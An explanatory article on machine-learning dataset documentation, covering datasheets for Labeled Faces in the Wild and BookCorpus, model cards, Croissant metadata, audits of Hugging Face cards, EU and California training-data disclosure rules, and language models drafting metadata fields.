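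A datasheet also doesn't establish construct validity, which means that data measure what they are supposed to measure. But it may contain enough information to show that they don't. If the datasheet for COMPAS stated that "reoffended" meant "arrested again", a reader could see the problem without further evidence.

The published article leaves out this list but describes other limits. Makers can't foresee every use of a dataset. Checking a dataset for bias often requires information on people's race or sex, which makers may lack for good privacy reasons. Writing a datasheet always takes time, though it may save makers from answering the same questions repeatedly. If a dataset changes constantly, its datasheet could be out of date within a day, because it describes one version.

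Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets therefore can't completely solve the problem of unwanted bias. Datasheets also can't prove that their answers are true, which seems a more serious limit because it affects even a simple dataset with one obvious use. A customer with a meter will probably catch a manufacturer that overstates a capacitor's capacitance, but a false statement that everyone in a dataset gave consent may never be discovered.

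### What a user would learn about Labeled Faces in the Wild

Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on two datasets. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. It contains 13,233 photographs of faces from online news articles. Researchers use it to test face verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person.

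Gebru and colleagues themselves wrote the datasheet for the pictures, using the dataset makers' papers and website and a later study of the people pictured. The 2020 version of their paper includes it, but the published article keeps only the datasheet for the film reviews.

A user learns from it that 77.5% of the people are male, and that 83.5% are white, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. Less than 2% appear to be 20 or younger. These figures were not available when the dataset came out. Researchers at Michigan State University produced them in 2014 by having three online workers judge each picture.

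The proportions matter to anyone who reads a test score. Suppose a program is wrong in 1% of comparisons of white or Asian faces and 20% of comparisons of Black faces. If the comparisons in a test follow the proportions in the dataset, the program will be wrong in only 2.6% of them. Its developers could advertise an accuracy of over 97%, and a buyer who hadn't seen the datasheet would have no reason to suspect the 20% error rate for Black faces.

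The section on preprocessing has a less obvious warning. The makers used the Viola-Jones detector to find faces in the news photographs, and kept only the faces it found. It rarely detects faces from the side, so the dataset contains few side views, and few faces seen from above or below. The dataset also has few pictures in very poor light. A program could do well on these pictures and still struggle with those from security cameras, which often film people from above in the dark. The datasheet adds that the detector may make more mistakes with some races or age groups than others, which would affect who got into the dataset.

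The names come from the newspapers' captions, so a wrong caption produces a wrong label. The people in the pictures did not consent to being in the dataset, and nobody explicitly told them about it. Gebru and colleagues recommend against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

The makers similarly warn on the home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, that they published the dataset to help researchers make progress, not to provide "a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

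On maintenance, the datasheet directs users to a list of known errors. *Labeled Faces in the Wild 人脸识别数据集*, a copy of the dataset's home page on a Chinese blogging site, reproduces the list, which includes five pairs of photographs with wrong labels. The makers left these pairs uncorrected and told users to do the same, because earlier researchers had tested their programs on them. A user who fixed the errors would get a score that wasn't quite comparable with anyone else's.

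The datasheet has faults of its own. It gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The first must be right, because it is the sum of the 1,680 people listed with two or more pictures and the 4,069 with one. The answer to whether people were notified is "Unknown", but two questions later the datasheet states that nobody had explicitly informed them. The question about sensitive data gives race and biometric data as examples. The answer is that nothing is confidential because everything came from news stories, but public information can still be sensitive.

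These slips would do users little harm, but they show why a datasheet's answers aren't proof, even when the people who invented datasheets wrote them. They also couldn't answer some questions, such as whether an ethics board had reviewed the project. They chose this dataset largely because its documentation was exemplary, so an outsider documenting an average dataset would presumably have to write "Unknown" much more often.

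### BookCorpus, six years late

BookCorpus is a much worse case. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected it from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own ebooks, and presented it at a conference in December 2015. They used it to train a program that matched dialogue in films with sentences in the corresponding books. Others then used it to train more than thirty influential language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models. Most of these later users knew only a short description of it and six summary statistics, such as the number of books and the average sentence length.

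In 2021, Bandy and Vincent published a datasheet for BookCorpus in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*. "Documentation debt" is the work that piles up when many people use a dataset that nobody has properly described. By 2021 the makers of BookCorpus no longer offered it for download, and Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security flaw in the makers' website, which they reported to the makers.

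The makers described a collection of 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones, so about 35% were repeats. Most of the repeated books appeared twice, but six appeared five times.

The duplicates did not necessarily matter for matching films with books. They can matter when training a language model, because the model trains on some authors' sentences several times as often as others'. They can also inflate test scores. If a researcher randomly sets aside a tenth of the files for testing, many of those files will have a copy in the training data, and the model may do well on them partly because it has already been trained on them.

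Ninety-eight files were empty. The makers had said they included only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that, including 291 with fewer than 10,000, which suggests that many had lost part of their text. About a quarter of the original books (2,865 of 11,038) were romance. Some of these were explicit and carried a warning that they were for adults, but users of a model trained on them would not see that warning.

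The copyright problems were visible in the text of the books. The dataset's makers had called them "free books", and they did cost nothing, but a sentence that appeared 111 times said that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes". A very similar sentence appeared 109 times. The writers had not agreed to have their books in the dataset, and one told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

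Some authors have since started charging. Bandy and Vincent could match 2,680 of the books to their current listings on Smashwords, and 323 of these were no longer free. Buying those 323 would have cost $930.18 in April 2021. They conclude that distributing BookCorpus violated the restrictions in many books, at least on a plain reading. They leave it to copyright experts to say whether it was illegal, since courts have sometimes accepted similar copying as fair use. They acknowledge that their own analysis went against the book authors' wishes.

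Anyone with the files could have found the duplicates, the empty files and the copyright notices at any time. An outsider can measure these features of a dataset, just as they can measure a capacitor. The datasheet prompted somebody to look. Anyone can answer its question about redundancies by counting, without special knowledge of BookCorpus.

Bandy and Vincent had much less success with questions about what the makers had done. They could not find out which of the researchers had collected the books, when, or whether they had kept the original files. They thought there had probably been no ethics review, because the makers' paper doesn't mention one. The makers said they set a minimum of 20,000 words to exclude short stories, which might be "noisier". Bandy and Vincent noticed that Smashwords has a button that shows only books "Over 20K words", and suspected that the number came from there.

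They could not confirm that their files were the ones other researchers had used to train BERT, although the files matched many of the statistics in the makers' paper. Some of the empty files may be books that somebody removed later.

A late datasheet can help users, but it can't guide the makers, who have already finished. If they had read the questions about consent and third-party restrictions before downloading the books, they might have left out those with copyright notices or written to the authors. By 2021, the models already existed, so Bandy and Vincent could only advise researchers to be cautious and to use a subset of the books that accounts for duplicates and copyright restrictions.

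Bandy and Vincent also added questions of their own, as Gebru and colleagues encourage people to do. One was how many people had written the books, which they estimated at about 3,490 using the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords in 2021. But their printed calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the correct number gives about 3,210. Readers can catch this mistake because Bandy and Vincent show their working, which the makers of BookCorpus did not do for the 11,038 figure.

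The new datasheet also had to reach the people who use the data. It appeared in conference proceedings, but many researchers get their datasets from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. In *Updating the dataset structure and considerations for using the data*, Yalagach, a user of the site, proposed copying information from Bandy and Vincent onto the site's BookCorpus page, where someone about to download the books would see it.

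## How do other kinds of documentation differ from datasheets?

A person has to write a datasheet, and another person has to read it. Other kinds of documentation are meant for different readers. Some include content that a program computes, some are files that software can read, and a few are much older than datasheets.

### Surveys, genes and FAIR data

Social scientists share surveys through archives that hold thousands of codebooks. In 1995 one of these archives, ICPSR at the University of Michigan, began work on the Data Documentation Initiative (DDI), a standard for codebooks that software can read. A printed codebook lists "9 = Missing Data" as a line of text, while a DDI file tags the 9 as a missing value for its variable, so a statistics program can drop it automatically.

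The standard also has fields for describing how researchers chose their sample, but these mostly hold ordinary prose. A program could use a DDI file for the invented hospital ward to drop the 99, but it could not use a note that staff measured only patients with suspected fever.

Biologists needed more than a list of codes to interpret microarray data. A microarray measures how active thousands of genes are in a sample, and its readings depend on the tissue, the treatment and the laboratory's procedure. In 2001 Alvis Brazma and colleagues proposed MIAME, the "minimum information about a microarray experiment". They argued that such data have meaning only in the context of a particular sample and the conditions under which researchers took it.

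MIAME covers the design of the experiment and of the array, the samples, how the laboratory applied them to the array, the measurements, and the controls that make different arrays comparable. Some leading journals soon required it for publication. But MIAME specified what researchers should report, not the file format, so an author could comply by writing prose that no program could interpret. Biologists later developed file formats for the same information.

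The FAIR principles, which Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016, are that data in every science should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, for programs as well as people. For example, a dataset should have a permanent identifier, and its metadata should remain available even if the data disappear. FAIR is a set of principles rather than a questionnaire or a file format, and it relies on each field's own standards, such as MIAME, for what to record about an experiment. The ward's spreadsheet could still mislead people who find it, even if it had a permanent identifier, a clear licence and an open file format.

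### Questions for language and health data

Datasheets are meant for any dataset, so they leave out questions that matter in only one field. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. In a data statement, the dataset's makers describe who spoke or wrote the language, who labelled it, what variety of language it is, and in what situation people produced it.

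For the hate-speech datasets that Maarten Sap and colleagues examined, a data statement could have told users that some of the tweets were in African American English and whether the labellers spoke it. Bender and Friedman want dataset makers to give the language variety both as a standard tag, such as "en-US", and in prose. A program can use the tag to find datasets in American English. But a tweet in African American English and a speech in the US Senate could both have that tag, so a user would need the prose to tell them apart.

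Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet's questions for medical data in *Healthsheet*, after interviewing 21 experts. They thought a general datasheet gave too little attention to a study's criteria for including patients and to how subjective medical labels can be. Their example is the EDSS, the most common scale for disability in multiple sclerosis, which was defined for men whom the US Army had hospitalised with the disease during the Second World War. Even if a dataset reported every patient's score accurately, a user would still want to know how well the scale suits women.

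Rostamzadeh and colleagues tried their questions on three public datasets: hospital records, clinical trials, and tests that patients took on smartphones. Even within medicine, one questionnaire has to cover very different problems, because users of smartphone tests need to know about the devices and users of trial data need to know who was eligible.

### Computed, layered and shorter documents

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in 2018, reduces the time makers spend writing documentation by having a program compute much of the content. It is named after the labels on food, which shoppers can read at a glance. Fabris and colleagues describe it as a quantitative complement to datasheets that covers how the values of each variable are distributed and how variables relate to one another.

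Such a program would have caught BookCorpus's repeated and empty files, but it would do less well on the hospital ward's data. For the four temperatures, it would report a maximum of 99 and no missing values. The maximum might make a reader suspicious. The count of missing values would be wrong, because the program looks for blanks and the staff had typed a number where a reading was missing. Later versions of the label rely more on written answers about intended uses and known problems.

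Readers also want different levels of detail, which computed statistics don't provide. Google's Data Cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson described in 2022, arrange the answers in three layers: an overview, technical detail, and the makers' reasons. For the ward, a reader might learn from the first layer that some readings are missing, from the second that 99 marks them, and from the third why staff typed a code instead of leaving the cell blank. A manager could stop after the first layer, but an analyst calculating a mean would need the second.

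Fabris and colleagues documented 226 datasets that researchers had used to study algorithmic fairness, but had the resources to write full datasheets for only the three most popular. For the whole collection they wrote much shorter "data briefs", which cover a dataset's purpose, its main features, any sensitive attributes such as sex or race, and how its makers assigned the labels. They sent questions to the datasets' makers and other knowledgeable people, and 79 of them gave feedback.

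A brief also lists the field a dataset comes from and the fairness problems that researchers have studied with it, so that people can search for suitable data. They evidently need the help, because the makers of one set of face photographs presented it as only the second with race labels, but Fabris and colleagues list four earlier ones, including Labeled Faces in the Wild. A datasheet for each of those four would not have prevented the mistake if nobody looking for race labels could find it.

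### Documents about models

Someone who uses a trained model may never see the data behind it, and even a perfect datasheet doesn't show how often the model is wrong. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed model cards to provide this information. A model card is a short document on a model's performance, intended uses and limits, with separate test results for different groups of people.

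In the earlier face-recognition example, a model card would show the high error rate for Black faces that the overall figure hid. It should also report results for combinations of groups, because a program can perform acceptably for women overall and for Black people overall but still do badly for Black women.

IBM's FactSheets, which Matthew Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2018, cover a whole AI service. A service that translates phone calls might use one model to recognise speech and another to translate it. A customer can't judge that service from two separate model cards, because the translation model may never have been tested on the speech model's mistakes. Arnold and colleagues based FactSheets on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard.

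Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding questions about attacks to both datasheets and model cards. In one type of attack, poisoning, someone slips misleading examples into the training data. Under the proposal, makers of a dataset would say:

- whether its purpose puts it at greater risk of attack;
- whether they took precautions when they processed it;
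- whether anyone has attacked it successfully;
- whether they will publish security updates.

Appel proposes adding a tenth section to model cards, covering topics such as security tests and limits on how many queries a user can send. Appel writes that existing standards have no specific security section, which is true of datasheets and model cards, but Arnold and colleagues had already included one in FactSheets.

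Appel acknowledges that public answers could help attackers, and that the people filling in the form may not know them. The question about past attacks seems the most useful, because a user who learns that someone tampered with a dataset can avoid it. But an empty list of attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a successful poisoning attack may go unnoticed.

### Croissant

Most of these documents are prose. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) criticizes such formats for overlapping, lacking a standard structure and not working with the tools people use to build models. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, maintains Croissant, a metadata format meant to solve these problems. A Croissant file accompanies the dataset and leaves the data unchanged.

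*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) describes four layers of information. The first holds general facts such as the dataset's name, description, version and licence. It uses a vocabulary that search engines can already process, so people can find the dataset through Google Dataset Search.

The second layer lists the files, their locations and their formats. It can include a checksum, a string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. With a published checksum, Bandy and Vincent could have checked in seconds whether their BookCorpus files were the originals.

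The third layer describes how the files are related. In PASS, a collection of photographs, for instance, the pictures are in one archive and facts about them are in a separate table. The Croissant file specifies how a program can match each picture with its row.

The fourth layer records what some of the fields mean, such as which column contains the labels and which examples are for testing. In PASS, it identifies two columns as latitude and longitude. In the swine flu spreadsheet, the same information would have explained the heading "long". It would also have let a program catch the swapped values for Australia, because Australia's longitudes are all above 90 degrees, the maximum for a latitude.

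MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) is a separate extension for what the group calls responsible AI. It lists 20 further fields, including how the makers collected the data, who labelled them, known biases, and uses the makers advise against. Many of these correspond to questions in a datasheet. Software can find the field on biases in any Croissant file and display it, which it can't reliably do with a datasheet in a PDF. But every field except the one for collection dates contains free text, even the one for the number of labels per item.

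Version 1.1, from early 2026, makes more of this readable by software. According to MLCommons (2026), makers can now record which people or programs carried out each processing step, using the W3C's provenance model of entities, activities and agents. They can also attach standard tags for permitted uses, such as "Non-Commercial Use", so that a program can check whether a planned use is allowed, although the check depends on the user describing that use accurately.

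### Who requires Croissant

MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. Few of their makers probably wrote it by hand, because Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate the files automatically. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, warns authors that these sites fill in only the core fields.

NeurIPS has a track for papers on datasets and evaluation. The track used to encourage authors to choose among datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels and Data Cards (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*). But in 2025 it made Croissant files compulsory, which gave reviewers a standard format to check. In 2026 it added a minimum set of responsible-AI fields (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

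NeurIPS now requires authors to describe their dataset's limitations, biases, sensitive information, suitable uses and social impact. They must also state whether any data are synthetic, which datasets theirs derives from, and how they collected and processed the data. Under suitable uses, NeurIPS asks them to name the real-world concept the data are meant to measure and give evidence that they do. This goes further than a datasheet. The makers of COMPAS would have had to argue that arrests are a good measure of reoffending, rather than just disclose that they had used them.

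NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if its Croissant file is invalid. The rule applies only to new datasets (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper that tests a new method on German Credit therefore doesn't need a Croissant file, and the rule does little for old datasets that many researchers still use.

### What software can check

| Format | Main readers | Who or what fills it in | Can software read it? |
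|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | anyone considering a dataset | people | not reliably |
| DDI codebook | survey researchers, archives | people, with computed counts | yes, except the prose |
| MIAME report | biologists | people | depends on the file format |
| Data statement | language researchers | people | the language tag |
| Nutrition Label (2018) | people choosing a dataset | largely a program | the statistics |
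| Data Card | readers with varied expertise | people, with some statistics | mostly not |
| Healthsheet | medical researchers | people | not reliably |
| Data brief | fairness researchers | outsiders, with makers' help | partly, for searching |
| Model card | people choosing a model | people, with test results | mostly not |
| FactSheet | customers of an AI service | the supplier | not reliably |
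| Croissant, core fields | programs, search engines | largely a program | yes |
| Croissant, responsible-AI fields | people | people | finds the text, can't judge it |

Fully machine-readable formats mostly record facts that software can also work out from the files. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a program that inspects a dataset and generates the Croissant file. It runs on the dataset maker's own computer, which is useful for hospitals that are not allowed to upload patient records. The program adds the responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them. For the ward, it could detect that the column holds decimal numbers, but someone would have to add that the patients all had suspected fevers.

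People also find the open-ended fields harder to agree on. Akhtar and colleagues had nine volunteers fill in 16 fields for ten well-known datasets, with three people per dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in wording between their answers averaged 0.55 for core fields and 0.41 for responsible-AI fields. This is weak evidence, because two people can describe the same bias in different words. The volunteers also came from Croissant's own community and had to look up the answers in other people's papers, which often didn't contain them.

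A later study, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of wording by asking people to judge whether answers that a language model had taken from papers were correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judges' agreement was 0.96 on whether a dataset is regularly updated but only 0.46 on how its makers cleaned it. Even a short field can be unclear. Agreement on the publisher's name was −0.09, slightly worse than chance, because some judges took "publisher" to mean the hosting site and others the conference or the authors' university.

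When a field accepts any text, software can't check whether the text belongs there. One responsible-AI field is for the type of data collection, and its recommended answers include "Surveys" and "Web Scraping". In its own example for a set of satellite images, MLCommons fills this field with the number and size of the images, which a program checking for text would accept.

A fixed list of answers would have caught the mistake, but makers would have to choose the nearest option when none fitted. MLCommons's list includes "direct measurement", which would be correct for the ward's temperatures, and a program could search for that answer and compare it across thousands of datasets. But it leaves out that nurses decided whom to measure. Explaining that takes a sentence that only someone who knew the ward could write.

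NeurIPS's online *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* shows authors which responsible-AI fields are present in their file. If the ward's staff typed "none" under limitations, the field would be present. A human reviewer might question the answer, but only if they suspected that something was missing.

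## Do dataset makers write the documentation?

A field for limitations helps only if the maker fills it in. Several research teams have counted how often makers leave it empty, mostly on Hugging Face, where a dataset's documentation page is called a dataset card. Makers can publish a dataset there without writing a card.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. About 58% had a dataset card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had any text on their card.

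People who download datasets are much more likely to get a card than these figures suggest, because the datasets with cards received 95.0% of all downloads. The site's community recommends five sections for a card. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had some content in all five, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Makers of popular datasets probably get more questions and so have more reason to write, but a good card may also attract users.

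Yang and colleagues measured completeness with a program that looked for section titles with text underneath, so "complete" documentation isn't necessarily correct or useful. Even in the top 100, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the words, while the descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%.

In a 1,000-word card, 2.1% is 21 words. That can be enough for a specific warning, such as "Staff took temperatures only from patients with suspected fever, so do not compare these readings with another ward's." But some makers are much vaguer. One card that Yang and colleagues quote warns of "a number of errors, omissions and inconsistencies", which gives a user nothing to act on.

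### What popular datasets leave out

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 100 popular datasets in more detail, 25 from each of four sites. They looked for specific pieces of information on the page where users download the data. They first published the results at a 2023 conference, so the figures date from 2023 or earlier.

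Information on uses was the most complete. For 95 of the 100 datasets, the page described tasks people had already used the data for, and 62 recommended uses. Only two named a use to avoid. About half described how the makers had collected the data, 39 described how they had sampled, cleaned or labelled them, and 19 gave the period of collection. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on whether they had consented. None of the 100 pages had a list of errors, which users of German Credit needed.

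The sites differed most on facts that some of them request or display as standard:

| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Updates to the dataset | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| How the makers collected the data | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

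Rondina and colleagues conclude that the sites strongly influence what gets documented. That seems right for licences and missing values. But another box on the form might not produce a good account of how people collected the data, because writing one takes much longer than choosing a licence from a list.

Newer counts suggest that the gaps have persisted as the site has grown. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face. All have a creation date, which the site itself records, but only 12.9% have a tag for their intended task and only 10.2% have a language tag. Some datasets contain no language, so a missing language tag is not always a gap in the documentation.

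Makers seem to write more when they publish a paper. In their CroissantMiner study, which measured how well people agree on metadata, Arda and colleagues also recorded what 102 papers about datasets contained. They found that 95% stated limitations and 74% discussed biases, both of which reviewers probably expect. But only 43% described the labellers, 26% gave the collection period, and 13% explained how the makers handled missing data. Only 24% stated the licence, which makers often put on the download page instead. A user who wants both the licence and the limitations may therefore have to read two documents, and someone who finds the data by searching Hugging Face may never open the paper.

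### Model cards have the same gaps

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) did a similar count for trained models. Of 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, 32,111 had a model card, which is about 43%, though the paper gives 44.2%. Among the models with cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Among the 100 most popular, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

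The evaluation sections also tended to report one overall score. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to show separate results for different groups, so a card can have an evaluation section and still lack those results.

The section on environmental impact was the rarest, appearing in 639 cards. Model-building software had apparently generated 542 of those sections from a fixed template. Without those 542, only about one card in 330 would have had a section on environmental impact.

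Two later audits are hard to compare with this one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% gave the model's architecture and roughly 60% gave out-of-scope uses. The apparent big improvement may come from the sample, which is small and may not be typical, since over 90% of its cards also state the computing power required.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models. A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for an AI model should include its datasets. Only 39.35% of the lists had any information about datasets. The share was 64.93% for models that cited a paper, which again suggests that people who write papers document more. Without dataset information, a user often can't find out which dataset's card to read.

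### Why makers skip the hard questions

In summer 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at a large technology company to fill in a datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and afterwards. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022) reports that most answers gave little detail, and that only one of the 11 datasheets analysed was consistently detailed. Its writer spent five to six hours on the exercise, but only one or two of those writing the answers. The others took between half an hour and three hours.

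The participants mostly thought documentation was useful, but they had little reason to spend time on it. One said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The same participant had learned that colleagues glance at the team's wiki and then set up a meeting to ask their questions anyway. A maker who expects that meeting will see less point in improving the wiki.

They also had trouble imagining a reader. Many left terms and tools unexplained, as the liver specialist did with "AFP", and several didn't know how much detail to give. One participant admitted to writing notes with only enough detail for themselves to understand. Another, asked whether the comments in a dataset had labels, said yes but didn't say what the labels were.

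Some participants didn't know the answers. Data scientists who received data from another team often couldn't say how that team had collected it, and engineers near the start of the process didn't know what others later did with it. Only one person asked a colleague to confirm an answer. The rest left gaps or wrote that they were unsure.

The hardest questions were about future uses. When asked which tasks their dataset should not be used for, five people said none, or something close to that. Others listed only uses that company policy or regulations prohibited. They knew which uses were allowed, but had thought much less about what might go wrong with them.

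In these interviews, fear of lawsuits came up as a reason to write documentation rather than to leave questions blank. A software engineer hoped datasheets would make colleagues less afraid of being disciplined for using data wrongly. But nearly all the participants were documenting datasets for use inside the company, where a frank answer carries little legal risk. A company that publishes a list of its sources faces more legal risk.

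The exercise was artificial. Participants got the full list of questions in a 15-page document, although Gebru and colleagues advise adapting the list. Ten participants chose datasets that kept growing, so a question like "how many instances are there?" had no lasting answer. In their normal work, people might write better datasheets or none at all. Heger and colleagues cite a survey of data scientists in which about 60% expected others to reuse their datasets, yet between a quarter and a third didn't label the columns.

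### What the law requires

If makers skip documentation because nobody rewards it, a legal duty might lead them to write it. The EU's AI Act contains two relevant sets of duties.

The first covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for credit or jobs. Under Article 10, a provider must manage the data used to train and test the system, including considering where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and whether they contain gaps or biases. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to include "datasheets" that describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them.

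These duties would have covered some of the problems described earlier. A bank that trained a credit model on German Credit would have to explain what the column for sex was supposed to measure. But the technical documentation is for regulators, so an outsider who wanted to reuse the data would not normally see it.

The duties do not apply yet either, so there is no evidence yet on how well companies comply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

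The second set of duties covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the amendment did not postpone it. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The EU's AI Office issued a six-page template in July 2025. Its sections cover general information, sources (public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data), and how the developer dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

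The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could enforce it only a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they may leave out information they can't recover without disproportionate effort, but must state and justify the gaps.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources, the approximate amount of data, whether the data include personal or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.

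In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that such summaries can do what legislators hope. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book learns little from "the data include copyrighted works" and would need a way to search the training data.

Shen and colleagues also note that outsiders can't easily check a summary. A model may have been trained on a text without being able to reproduce it, and questioning the model won't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Regulators may not check much either. The European Commission will not conduct "content-level audits", though it can act on complaints, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

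### What developers published in Europe

For the first few months, the largest developers published almost nothing under the EU rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, with documentation that only briefly described its training data.

In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. It found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It graded all five using 242 checks, some on whether the information was clear and complete ("transparency") and others on whether people could find, understand and use it ("usefulness").

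The best document was for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public project, and got an A and an A+. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the template's question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as a legal summary.

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab, the research group that two of the three graders belong to, counted 39 by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Some of the increase comes from new models. Still, all six developers that had published nothing in January now have at least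 one summary on the list, so the threat of fines probably worked.

It has worked less well on the content. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The grades reflect one group's view of what matters, and the group treats optional fields as compulsory. The grades also favour developers with simple sources, such as Bria AI, which trains only on licensed material and so has much less to disclose.

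In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that regularly adds new editions, but didn't say which editions. A website's owner therefore can't look up whether the site was included. The template also asks which web domains the developer's own software collected from, but no developer named specific sites. Some didn't even give the software's name, which site owners need in order to block it.

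The summaries also didn't mention the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Developers may have left them out because they feared giving their opponents evidence, or because they wanted to hide their methods from competitors. Either would be a stronger reason to omit information than the lack of time that Heger's participants complained of, and a better template won't remove either one.

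Enforcement may still improve the summaries. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office would probably deal with safety and security first, but the AI Accountability Lab says it is now investigating the summaries as well.

### Can software do the writing?

When dataset makers lack the time to write documentation, a language model could write a first draft. In a 2026 study, Arda and colleagues tested this by giving models the text of papers about datasets and asking them to fill in 30 Croissant fields, leaving blank anything a paper didn't cover.

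The researchers needed correct answers to score the results against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted all 30 fields for 102 papers, and 22 volunteers compared the drafts with the papers, with at least three people checking each answer. The researchers then tested other models on 88 of these papers. A program compared short facts, such as the licence, with the correct answers. Another language model scored longer answers 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

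Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.709. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra weren't in the test and might do better. Its scores varied enormously by field:

| Field | Score of the best system | Papers that cover it (of 88) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0.98 | 88 |
| How the makers collected the data | 0.94 | 88 |
| Limitations | 0.87 | 85 |
| Known biases | 0.66 | 68 |
| Number of labels per item | 0.55 | 53 |
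| Sensitive personal information | 0.53 | 26 |
| Licence | 0.42 | 22 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.25 | 11 |

The model did worst on subjects that few papers cover, probably in large part because it scored zero whenever it filled in a field that should have been blank. Scores also fell steadily as papers became less well documented, but paper length made no measurable difference.

The researchers also built four systems that split the job into several steps. All four did worse than the same model given the whole paper at once. Among the responsible-AI fields whose answers were in the paper, the simpler method left 2.4% blank, while the four systems left between 10.9% and 14.8% blank.

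Made-up answers were fairly rare in Sonnet 4.5's original drafts, at less than 2% of the total. The volunteers rated about one answer in six in these drafts as partly or wholly wrong. Of these errors, 43.0% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were in the wrong field, and 9.7% were made up.

A model that reads a paper can copy what the dataset's maker wrote into a form that other software can search, but it can't supply what the maker left out. The 102 papers didn't contain answers for more than a quarter of the fields. The quality of the result depends on somebody having recorded the facts, as it does with OpenAI's descriptions of tables, which a program derives from code.

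### Would a draft stop makers from thinking?

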